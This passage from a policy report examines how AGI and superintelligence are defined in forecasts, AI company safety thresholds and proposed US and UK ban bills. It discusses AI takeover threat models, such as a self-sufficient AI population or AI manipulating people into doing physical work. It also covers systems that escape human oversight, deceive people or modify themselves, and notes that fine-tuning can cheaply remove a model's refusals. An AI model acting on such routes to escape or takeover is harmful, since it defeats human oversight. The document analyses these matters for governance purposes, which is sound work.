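| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Effects on GDP and employment | No large effects yet (most forecasters) | No large effects yet |

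Todd had expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97 per cent only in 2030, and he was more optimistic than most. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did somewhat better, and the heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic. Todd attributes his errors partly to uncertainty about whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. He also thinks he misread low scores. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is as large a step as a rise from 10 to 20, so a model that scores 4 per cent may be much closer to success than it looks.

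The largest error was in mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054, but AI did so in 2026. Todd had given this a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a wide gap between difficult problems with known answers and new ones. The gap turned out to be small, which is some reassurance for people who use benchmarks to estimate real-world ability.

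Forecasters were far too cautious about test scores, slightly too cautious about the use of AI at work, and roughly right about GDP and employment. This record gives someone who defines AGI by test performance good reason to move their forecast much earlier, but gives less reason to do so for a milestone that depends on economic effects. Todd chose which predictions to review, and 18 months is a short period, so the record is better evidence of the direction of future errors than of their size.

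The dates from 2023 deserve particular caution because the same profession that gave them was wrong by nearly three decades about mathematics. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which reports newer results from AI Impacts, describes advanced AI as coming "sooner than we thought", but people still quote 2047 as the field's current view.

### Time horizons

These milestones are yes-or-no events. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, instead measures capability on a continuous scale. Its "time horizon" is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model completes with a given success rate. A model with a four-hour horizon succeeds at that rate on tasks that take a skilled person four hours, even if the model finishes them in ten minutes.

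To find the horizon, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and has the model attempt the same tasks. Models succeed at most short tasks and fail at more of the long ones. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the results, with the logarithm of task length on the horizontal axis. In simplified form, the probability of success is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*b* × *d*))

where *d* is the number of times the task length must double to reach the 50 per cent horizon, and *b*, the slope, determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For a task longer than the horizon, *d* is negative.

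Suppose a model has a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours and a slope of 0.7. A four-hour task is two doublings short of 16 hours, so *d* is 2 and the probability of success is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−1.4)), or about 80 per cent. The model's 80 per cent horizon is therefore about four hours, and stricter standards shorten the horizon much further.

| Success rate required | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
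| 80% | 4 hours |
| 90% | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| 95% | 52 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes |

Depending on the success rate required, this model's time horizon is two days of work or ten minutes. The choice of success rate also moves a forecast. If horizons doubled every six months, the 80 per cent horizon would reach 16 hours about a year after the 50 per cent horizon did, and the 99 per cent horizon would reach it more than three years after. The 99 per cent figure needs some caution because it depends on the far end of the curve, where a few badly designed tasks can affect the result more than the model's ability does.

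On 8 May 2026, METR reported an 80 per cent horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. With a slope of 0.7, that would imply a 50 per cent horizon of about 12 hours. In October, Todd thought his forecast of six hours at 80 per cent by the end of the year was on track.

The Forecasting Research Institute had asked its panel about the same measure, with a baseline of 1.5 hours on 20 April. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and Mythos came close to that before the survey closed. Experts gave a median date of 2030 for an 8-hour horizon, superforecasters 2028, and the public 2037.

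The experts' two answers imply very different rates of progress. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in about eight months means one doubling every seven months. Growth from 3.4 to 8 hours takes only one and a quarter more doublings, yet the experts allowed more than three years for it. They may have expected progress to slow sharply, but the question format may also have contributed. One question asked for the length of the horizon on a given date, and the other asked for the date when it would reach a given length. In the AI Impacts survey, a similar change of format doubled the expected wait.

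A continuous measure lets people with different definitions of AGI use the same data. If someone's definition requires projects that take a person a month, or about 167 working hours, Mythos was between five and six doublings short at 80 per cent. Another person might require a year, but the two can still check each other's forecast of the trend.

The task set limits what the trend can show. It consists mainly of software tasks that a computer can score, so a long horizon is weak evidence of ability in nursing, negotiation or managing people. Most tasks also come with clear instructions, unlike many jobs. Long tasks are expensive to include, since timing a 100-hour task means paying a skilled person to do it. As models succeed at nearly everything in the set, METR has to estimate their horizons from a small number of very long tasks.

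*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of work, with more than 6,000 text-based tasks from a US government database of occupations and over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers. On tasks that take people an hour and a half, models succeeded about 60 per cent of the time in spring 2024 and more than 70 per cent of the time by late summer 2025. Progress came broadly across tasks instead of in sudden jumps on a few, which suggests that the improvement is not limited to software.

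If those trends continue, Mertens and colleagues expect models to complete most text-based tasks with success rates of 88 to 97 per cent by 2030. This forecast is compatible with the expert panel's date of 2050 because the panel set a higher standard. Mertens and colleagues count work of "minimally sufficient quality" as a success, on tasks they had selected as suitable for language models. The panel's definition requires better work than nine in ten professionals produce, in every non-physical occupation. A system could easily meet the first standard two decades before the second.

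### Milestones that avoid the word AGI

Some forecasters have dropped the term AGI and instead forecast events that matter for a particular reason. One is the automation of AI research, which matters because AI that improves AI could speed up all later progress. Some legislators want to prohibit it. Researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) mostly expected this automation to happen in three stages. AI first makes human researchers faster, then handles parts of a project while people set the direction, and finally carries out whole research cycles alone. A forecast of "automated AI research" could refer to any of these stages, and the first has arguably arrived.

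The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study that avoided this problem by having forecasters estimate the chance that AI would soon advance as much in two years as it had in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20 per cent among AI forecasting experts and 8 per cent among superforecasters. Automated research matters because it could speed up progress, and this question covers faster progress whoever or whatever does the research. But resolving the question would require measuring six years of progress in a unit that still works for much stronger systems.

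The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts an "Automated Coder". *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The definition needs no benchmark and reflects what the technology is worth to people who know it well. But no company has to make this choice, so observers can only guess what it would do. The project originally used METR's time horizons to estimate when the milestone would arrive, so its forecast also depended on the limits of METR's tasks.

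Ajeya Cotra proposes a far more demanding milestone in Planned Obsolescence, the newsletter she edits. She calls it a "self-sufficient AI population", meaning a set of AI systems, together with their chips, power stations, factories and robots, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The systems would have to repair the power grid, mine quartz for silicon, make the chips and put up buildings to hold them. Eventually they would also have to invent replacements for whatever ran out.

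Cotra chose this milestone because she studies whether AI could take over the world. An AI that killed everyone before it could maintain its own power supply would soon shut down too, so self-sufficiency is a precondition for the worst outcome she considers. But AI systems could take over without being self-sufficient by controlling people and making them do the physical work, so Cotra warns against waiting for self-sufficiency before taking precautions.

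Unlike most definitions of AGI, this one depends on deployment. If AI could run a power station but people still ran it, the AI population would not be self-sufficient. Morris and colleagues ruled out deployment conditions, but Cotra considers this one an advantage. She expects AI companies and chip manufacturers to automate their own work within a couple of years of being able to, and thinks that anyone who disagrees is disagreeing about the future rather than about the meaning of a term.

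In early 2026, Cotra thought that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. Some people already regarded Claude Opus 4.5 as AGI. Cotra disagreed, partly because it could not run a profitable vending machine, but she expected many of them to find her forecast absurd. If she is right about their reaction, people who say that AGI is here may expect slower change than people who say it is not, so knowing whether someone thinks AGI has arrived is not enough to tell how much change they expect.

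The milestone is vivid but would be hard to verify. Nobody can run the experiment, and Cotra expects a period when people still do occasional jobs throughout the supply chain and it is unclear whether they could be replaced. Forecasters could instead ask about parts of the milestone, such as whether a chip factory will run for a year without anyone entering the building. That question would be much easier to settle and much less frightening, but it would not cover other parts of the supply chain, such as the quartz mine.

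### Today's systems under each definition

The next table applies these milestones, and some definitions from earlier sections, to the leading systems of December 2026.

| Definition or milestone | Do today's systems qualify? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Every task, better and more cheaply than people | No | Physical work, such as wiring a house |
| Metaculus, "weakly general" | Open to dispute | A retired conversation test and a limit on training data |
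| Metaculus, "general" | Very probably not | It requires skilled robotic assembly |
| Expert panel's definition of AGI | Very probably not | One weak non-physical occupation is enough to fail |
| OpenAI Charter, counting only computer-based work | Open | Too few tests on long projects without supervision |
| Well-educated adult, cognitive test battery | Unknown | GPT-5 scored 57 and newer models have no published score |
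| 8-hour software tasks at 80 per cent success | Not as of May | The best horizon was then 3 hours and 6 minutes |
| Automated Coder | Open to dispute | No company has to choose between AI and its engineers |
| Self-sufficient AI population | No | People still run the mines, power stations and chip factories |

Three of the nine verdicts are open or disputed because of the wording or a lack of tests, and a fourth is unknown because nobody has published a score. More capable models would eventually settle some of these four, but others need a decision about what the words mean or someone to fund the test.

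A forecaster who wants to be certain of getting an answer to a question about computer-based work could ask something like, "Will one AI system on sale on 31 December 2029 complete at least half of 200 new freelance projects, without human help and for no more than the freelancers' fees?" The resolution criteria would have to name an organisation to choose the projects, in proportion to what clients spend on each kind of work, and keep them secret until the test. They would also have to specify which software the system can use and how many attempts it gets. Clients could decide whether to accept each piece of work without knowing whether the AI produced it.

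Even this question could end up as "Ambiguous" if the organisation closed or ran out of money. The criteria should name a substitute judge and specify what happens if nobody runs the test. Cancelling the question is better than the simpler default of "no", which would make the forecast partly a prediction about funding. It is also better to set aside the money for the test when the question opens.

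## Capability definitions in laws, bills and company safety rules

A court has to decide whether a defendant broke the law even if the law is badly worded, whereas a forecasting website can resolve a badly worded question as "Ambiguous". The two best-known laws on advanced AI now in force, the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, do not depend on a definition of AGI or ASI. They regulate AI models by their generality and the amount of computation used to train them. Newer bills in the United States and the United Kingdom would ban ASI itself, so their drafters have had to define it.

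### General-purpose and frontier models

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, defines a "general-purpose AI model" as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The definition includes no comparison with human performance, so a model can qualify even if it does every task worse than a trained person. Under guidelines the European Commission published in 2025, a model should normally qualify if its training took more than 10^23 operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication) and it can generate text, speech, images or video. A model that can do only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech, does not qualify, however much computation its training took.

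Under the EU AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model has some duties, mainly to document the model and respect copyright. Stricter duties, including testing for serious risks and reporting incidents, apply to models with "systemic risk", chiefly those with "high-impact capabilities". The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The standard therefore rises as models improve, without any amendment, and the most advanced model always meets it. Read strictly, however, the definition would stop covering a model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon once rivals overtook it, even though the model would be as dangerous as before.

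The Commission rarely needs to make that comparison, because the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing this threshold, or of learning that it will. It may then argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, based on factors such as its benchmark results and number of users.

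California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. A foundation model is one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. The definition does not require anyone to test what the model can do, and the developer cannot rebut the classification. The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

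Other legislators reuse such terms, though the numbers in the definitions vary more than the wording. Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time* (2026) observes that legal definitions are "recycled throughout the lawmaking process". For example, a draft federal bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, defines both "frontier model" and "large frontier developer", according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*.

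| Law or bill | Training operations | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | 10^23 | The model normally counts as general-purpose |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The law presumes high-impact capabilities, but the developer can object |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | The model is a frontier model |
| US Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025 bill) | 10^26 | The developer must submit to federal testing |
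| US Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (2026 bill) | 10^25 | Development pauses, then requires a federal charter |

### Computing power as a stand-in for capability

Training computation is a proxy threshold, a measurable stand-in for capability. Its great advantage is timing. A developer can calculate the figure before training starts, when there is no dangerous system yet and nothing to test. A common approximation for language models is

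operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold and below the Californian one. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on the same text takes 6.3 × 10^24 and is below both.

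The larger model may not be the more dangerous one, because training methods improve and the computation needed for a given ability falls. If it fell by a factor of three each year, an ability that took 10^26 operations at first would take about 3.3 × 10^25 after one year and 3.7 × 10^24 after three. By then a model could have the same ability without crossing any threshold in the table except the lowest. A fixed threshold would also cover more and more models that had become ordinary, as US export controls on "high-performance computers" came to cover ordinary computers in the 1990s.

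The count also leaves out what happens after training. A model can solve harder problems if its user lets it reason for longer, gives it better software or runs a thousand copies, and none of this adds to the training computation. Small modifications raise a similar difficulty. Training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests takes a tiny fraction of the original training computation. But under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally becomes responsible for the result as its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of that computation. For the 400-billion-parameter model, a third is 1.2 × 10^25 operations.

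A legislature can therefore sensibly use computation to decide which developers to inspect, but not which systems are safe. The AI Act comes close to this division by treating its computation threshold as a presumption that evidence can overturn. It also lets the Commission amend the threshold. The US bill of 2025 is more rigid because, under the text published by the U.S. Senate, the Secretary of Energy could propose a replacement for the 10^26 threshold, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution.

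### Three definitions of superintelligence

The 2025 bill, from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, combines this proxy with a definition of ASI. An AI counts as ASI if it has all three of these characteristics, or can easily be modified to have them: it can work autonomously and effectively for long stretches in open-ended environments, it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks, and it can potentially change its own functions in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight".

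That last condition is hard to apply, since an informed guess could satisfy either "potentially" or "could plausibly". But whether a system meets it matters very little, because the U.S. Senate text imposes duties only on developers whose systems pass the computation threshold. Those developers would have to join the testing programme and hand over code, training data or model weights on request, and would face fines of at least $1 million a day for refusing. The definition of ASI is used only to set research for the Department of Energy, where vagueness does little harm. Department officials would assess whether systems might reach ASI and draw up options for preventing or managing it, including nationalisation.

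Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, whether someone goes to jail could depend on how ASI is defined. The lawmakers changed their description of ASI within three weeks of announcing the bill. The summary of 3 September covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the text introduced on 23 September as covering a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) and *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (Roll Call, 2026) also describe a system that "exceeds" human performance.

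If these accounts paraphrase the bill accurately, the revision fixed two faults. A system exactly as good as a person would no longer count as superintelligent, and "most" sets a higher bar than "a broad range". The bill still doesn't specify how far a system must surpass humans, though, and it is unclear from these accounts whether those humans are typical adults or leading experts.

A system also counts as ASI under the introduced text if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The summary from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders had listed "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" as a form of disempowerment. A well-run disinformation campaign might undermine a government, which is a much smaller feat than disempowering humanity.

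Legislators in Britain are considering a ban too, as Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, describes. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a May 2026 draft by a group that campaigns against superintelligence, dispenses with human cognitive performance altogether. It defines an ASI system as an AI system that can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant authorities. These are the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. (Bills often change before and after their introduction, as the American one did, so the British clauses discussed below are those of the draft.)

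| | US bill of 2025 | US bill of September 2026 | UK draft of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with people | Match or exceed | Exceed | No comparison |
| Range of abilities | Most domains or tasks | Most domains or tasks | Any, if they defeat the authorities |
| Autonomy | Long periods in open-ended environments | Not a separate condition | Not a separate condition |
| Danger | Might escape human control by changing itself | Could destroy or disempower humanity | Could seriously damage national security |
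| Conditions needed | All three | Superior cognition or the danger | The danger, caused by defeating authorities |
| Maximum sentence for building it | None | 20 years | Life |

A system that can break into almost any computer and hide from investigators, but is mediocre at everything else, fails the 2025 test because it lacks breadth. Under the 2026 bill it is ASI only if those skills are enough to disempower humanity. Under the British draft it is probably ASI if it could do serious damage, because it can circumvent the police. A court might have to decide whether evading one of the four authorities is enough or whether a system must be able to defeat them all. "Circumvent" is much weaker than "neutralise", since criminals often circumvent the police without neutralising them. The draft therefore relies mainly on the phrase "serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" to separate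 ASI from ordinary malware.

The isolated superintelligence that answers written questions on a guarded computer would qualify under the 2026 bill because it exceeds human cognition. The British draft does not settle whether "can" includes what a system could do with access it does not yet have.

### Precursors in the American bill

Both bans also cover precursors to ASI, which are abilities, resources or research goals that may lead to it, so a prosecutor might never need to prove that anyone had built ASI. According to Del Schlangen, writing in the American libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026, the Sanders–Casar bill lists six precursor characteristics and uses the term for any trait of a system that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of them. Deployment includes use inside the company that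 built the system.

Reason and Roll Call between them describe five of the six:

- the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development
- the capacity to circumvent restrictions in order to hack into computers
- the capacity to help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- the capacity to deceive humans
- the capacity to modify its own functions

The two American bills therefore combine characteristics in opposite ways. A system that lacks any one characteristic falls outside the 2025 bill's definition, so the result in effect depends on its weakest characteristic, whereas under the precursor clause it depends on the strongest. If a system had an independent 20 per cent chance of showing each characteristic, it would have less than a 1 per cent chance of showing all three in the 2025 bill and a 74 per cent chance of showing at least one of the six precursors.

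Some of these characteristics also appeared in software long before advanced AI. Poker programs deceive human opponents by bluffing, and many ordinary programs update themselves. The bill may define deception and self-modification more narrowly than the reporter's summary shows, but if it does not, it could ban a poker program as a precursor to superintelligence.

The ban on possession widens the bill's reach further. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone can download them. If such a model turned out to have one of the six traits, every university laboratory with a copy would possess a banned system. Users of a closed model would be less likely to violate the possession ban, since only the developer holds the model, but they might still be deploying it.

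### Resources, skills and accelerants

The British draft divides precursors into three kinds and treats each differently.

| Precursor | What the draft requires ministers to list | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Resource | Computing capacity for AI | Designated suppliers record their customers and report to the government |
| Skill | Hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, developing dangerous technology | Developers take precautions to avoid material improvements |
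| Accelerant | Automated AI research and development | Nobody may pursue it |

A resource is something essential to building ASI that officials can measure by quantity. Under the draft, major suppliers of computing capacity would have to register who uses it and, as far as they know, for what. Every supplier would have to report a suspicion that a customer was using it to commit an offence under the bill. The draft sets no general cap on computing capacity.

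The rules on skills would require developers to filter training data for content likely to improve a listed skill and to avoid rewarding behaviour that would improve it during training. Developers would also have to manage abilities that are harmless in themselves but carry over to a listed skill. Programming is an example, because a model that gets better at finding bugs in its own code also gets better at finding them in a bank's software. An improvement is "material" if a person with relevant expertise would see it as a meaningful increase in the skill. Almost every new leading model would probably show a material improvement in hacking.

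A material improvement creates a presumption that the developer's activities carried a substantial risk of leading to ASI, but it does not automatically make the developer guilty. The court would then ask whether a reasonable person with the same knowledge and resources would have gone ahead, and would consider the precautions the developer took. Deliberate improvement is more serious because the draft treats activities "designed to produce" a material improvement in a listed skill as a way of facilitating ASI. The maximum sentence is life. A security company that trained a model to attack its clients' networks, to find weaknesses before real attackers did, could fall under this clause, and the draft does not accept good intentions as a defence.

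Each listed skill counts only if the system can use it "independently". The draft allows human involvement that is nominal, limited to supplying resources or carrying out the system's instructions, or otherwise too small to meaningfully direct the important steps. Suppose a criminal tells a system to break into a hospital's network. The system acts independently if it finds the flaw, writes the attack and gets in, even though a person chose the target. It still acts independently if it hires a courier to plug in a device, because the courier only follows its instructions. It does not act independently if the criminal picks the flaw and plans each stage while the system only writes the code it is asked for.

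This is a workable way to classify networks of agents too, even though most of them start from some human instruction.

The test also misses help given to a person who directs the work. If a student directed every stage of making a pathogen and a model explained each one, the model would not be acting independently, so its advice would not count as a listed skill. The American precursor on weapons does cover such help. The British drafters were evidently more worried about AI that acts for itself than about people who misuse it. But "high-risk technology" in the British draft includes vehicles and robots capable of causing physical harm, so a system that could design a delivery van on its own might have a precursor skill.

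An accelerant is a scientific or technical objective, not a resource or an ability, so a company can break the rule by pursuing one without achieving it. Under the draft, anyone in Britain who intentionally worked toward OpenAI's goal of a fully autonomous AI researcher would be committing an offence from the first day, whatever their current models could do. The maximum penalty is the same as for building ASI, which for a company is a fine of £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

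### Whether AI already automates AI research

Both bans single out the automation of AI research, which makes it a good test of whether anyone can apply their wording. The evidence from late 2026 is unusually direct but inconclusive.

Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) covers Google DeepMind's account of its own work that October. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its overall progress. In late November, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, nevertheless called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. The term means AI helping to build better AI, which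 then helps to build the next.

According to Reason, METR estimated in early November that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development.

Under the words "automate or greatly accelerate", a prosecutor can argue either that a system automates the research or that it greatly accelerates it. The outcome of the first argument depends on how much of the research a system has to automate.

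| Reading of the American precursor | Evidence | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Automate any part of AI research | About 12 per cent of DeepMind's code changes needed no person | Yes |
| Automate most of it | About 88 per cent still needed one | Not shown |
| Automate whole research projects | Neither DeepMind's figure nor METR's estimate measures this | Not shown |
| "Greatly accelerate" it | Progress at Anthropic about twice as fast, mostly because of AI | Open to dispute |

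The lowest reading would have outlawed software that Google had in 2017, which automatically searched for better neural network designs. The higher readings are more sensible, but the DeepMind figure cannot show whether a system meets them. Code changes vary enormously in importance, from correcting a spelling mistake to introducing a new way of training models. More fundamentally, the figure describes how people at DeepMind use AI, while the American precursor concerns what a system can do. A company that made a person review every change would report 100 per cent human involvement even if its AI could do all the work.

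On the second route, METR's estimate leaves open how much AI sped up research. As a rough calculation, call the earlier rate of progress 1 and the new rate 2. If AI accounts for more than half of the increase, the rate without that extra help would have been below 1.5, so AI made research more than a third faster. If AI accounts for all of the increase, it made research twice as fast. A jury could reasonably think that doubling the pace "greatly" accelerates research but that adding a third does not.

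Schlangen thinks the first route is enough. When the sponsors announced the bill, they said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers. Those are two of the six precursors, so by the sponsors' description the bill would outlaw leading systems already in use. A press release does not bind a court, but a defence lawyer would struggle to argue that the sponsors had only future systems in mind.

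Under the British test, a system would have "material autonomy" if it determines or materially influences the objectives, designs or methods of the research, and no person has specified or approved them before each important stage. A laboratory could therefore stay within the law by requiring approval at each stage, however capable its AI was. This rewards human oversight, which the American precursor does not. But although the draft says that "nominal or perfunctory" involvement by a person does not count for skills, it has no such exclusion for approving research, so an employee who approved plans without reading them might keep the whole programme legal.

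A California bill introduced on 7 December 2026 aims to slow automated research without requiring anyone to judge whether a model can do it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, explain that the bill would apply to developers who spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past year and have trained a model with more than 10^25 operations. It would cap the share of computing power they may devote to such research, and make them wait for a set period after last changing a model's weights before using it to automate their own research. During the wait, they could test the model, sell access to it or use it for safety and security. Inspectors would need accounts and computer logs to enforce this, but would not have to judge whether a model is superintelligent. Lifland and colleagues advised one of the bill's co-sponsors and strongly support it. Mowshowitz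 (2026), in *RTFB*, also endorses it, but expects "some very good objections" to its main provisions.

### Objections to the bans and the replies

In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* (2025), published a year before the American ban appeared, the lawyer Katalina Hernandez criticises campaigners who define AGI as whatever could lead to human extinction. She argues that a ban defined only by its outcome cannot apply until the harm has happened, and that extinction would leave nobody to enforce it. She wants legislators to ban concrete precursors with clear thresholds, as nuclear treaties did, and to hold developers strictly liable for crossing them, regardless of intent.

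The argument is not quite right. The law can ban a bomb for what it could do before it explodes, and the British draft similarly covers systems that "can cause" serious damage. But her objection still holds as a problem of proof, because an expert can examine a bomb or set off another from the same batch, whereas nobody can safely test whether an AI could overthrow a government. A court would have to predict what a system could do from evidence of less dangerous behaviour, in a case that could carry a life sentence.

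Both bans contain precursors, the kind of solution Hernandez asked for, but few of these precursors have crisp thresholds. Terms such as "greatly accelerate" and "meaningful increase" are matters of judgement. Computing capacity is the exception. Like the fissile material in nuclear treaties, it is physical and countable, though the comparison would no longer hold if somebody found a way to build ASI with little computation.

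Companies can get around a precise list. The federal assault weapons ban of 1994 to 2004 named particular models and features, and manufacturers responded by removing a listed feature and selling a very similar rifle. Hernandez expects companies to find ways to satisfy a measure while defeating its purpose, at least if the only penalty is a fine afterwards. For example, a developer could keep a model's training just below 10^25 operations and compensate by letting the model reason for longer.

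In Reason, Schlangen makes almost the reverse complaint, that the American bill punishes systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. That objection would also rule out licensing rules for reactors and new drugs, which apply before anyone is hurt. The more specific complaints are harder to answer. The bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and doesn't define it, although Representative Casar has cited the bill as a model for a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement. Criminal liability covers reckless as well as intentional violations, but a developer can hardly judge whether it is taking an unreasonable risk of building a banned system if it cannot tell which systems the bill bans.

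Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he hoped for medical breakthroughs. According to Roll Call, he told people who prefer voluntary commitments that letting companies act on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". That is a good argument for regulation, but it does not help a developer understand the definition. Resistbot's public petition, *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, addresses the definition more directly. It attributes to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy the argument that laws routinely regulate categories whose boundaries require expert interpretation, and that by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent, it may be too late to act.

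Yampolskiy's reply is persuasive for the bill's licensing provisions but weaker as a defence of its prison sentences. A Department of Artificial Intelligence with technical staff could decide case by case which systems need a charter, and a company that disagreed would lose time and money. The summary from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders compares the 20-year maximum sentence to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, but an AI developer, unlike someone building a nuclear weapon, may not know before starting work whether the system will meet the legal definition.

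The British draft's enforcement provisions contain a better model. The Home Secretary could issue an emergency direction when a listed skill has reached, or is approaching, a level that poses a material risk to national security, even if the developer has broken no rule. The direction would have to give its grounds and evidence, and would last at most six months unless renewed. Disobeying it would carry up to two years in prison. Officials would therefore make the uncertain judgement about risk, and the criminal offence would be disobeying a clear written order.

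Even here a developer could struggle to contest the judgement. The draft would let inspectors test a system without the developer watching and stop the developer from keeping details of the tests. This secrecy keeps companies from training their models to pass, but it also means a company might have to stop work because of tests it had never seen.

Cappelletti reports that several employees of leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, have endorsed the American bill, but considers it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

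### Company thresholds for specific dangers

AI companies began setting their own thresholds well before these bills. Each threshold in their published safety rules names a dangerous ability and links it to precautions, such as tighter security or limits on who can use the model. The rules mostly do not address when a system becomes AGI.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks AI capabilities in biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. A model reaches High for biological and chemical weapons if it can give people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High, and at Critical it also requires them during development.

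In their thresholds for AI research, the companies were trying to describe much the same ability as the American phrase "automate or greatly accelerate", so it is useful to compare the two.

| Company rules, 2025 versions | Threshold for AI research |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | As useful as giving every researcher a highly capable mid-career engineer as an assistant |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman AI researcher, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
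| Anthropic, lower threshold | Able to do all the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely |
| Anthropic, higher threshold | Two years' progress in one, at the average rate from 2018 to 2024 |
| Google DeepMind | Able to replace any Google team working on AI capabilities, at a comparable cost |

These thresholds are still hard to measure, but each gives an evaluator a quantity to estimate or a job to compare with. A doubling like the one METR found at Anthropic would fall well short of OpenAI's fivefold standard. It is not directly comparable to Anthropic's higher threshold, though the two sound similar. METR measured improvement on well-specified tasks against a recent period when progress was already fast, while Anthropic's threshold concerns the growth of effective computing power since 2018. A legislator who wanted to make "greatly" more precise could start from any of these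 numbers.

Companies can also act before they know whether a model has crossed a threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help someone with basic technical training make a biological or chemical weapon, although it had not concluded that the model could. This standard suits an early warning but would be unacceptable as a basis for a criminal conviction.

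OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra's cybersecurity abilities because it judged that the model could attack well-protected systems. It did this even though its president left readers to decide whether Astra was AGI, which shows how little such decisions depend on that term.

The main weakness of company thresholds is that the companies control them. A company writes its own thresholds, usually runs the tests, interprets the results and may revise the wording when a model comes close. California's SB 53 reduces this discretion a little. Large developers must publish how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, and they face civil penalties if they do not follow their published framework, but they can still choose the thresholds.

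A list of specific dangers also covers only those its writers thought of. OpenAI's three categories do not include acquiring money, which the British draft treats as a precursor skill because an AI with funds could rent computers and hire people. A broad definition of ASI would in principle cover unlisted dangers, though officials would still have to recognise them in time.

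## Whether governance recognises AGI or creates it as a legal status

A company can rewrite its safety thresholds and a legislature can redefine ASI, but neither decision changes what any system can do. A program that can break into a hospital's network has that ability even in a country with no AI laws. A law can add a legal status, such as "ASI system", with duties and penalties attached. That status depends on governance, and a capability-based definition can supply only part of it.

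### Rules that create a status

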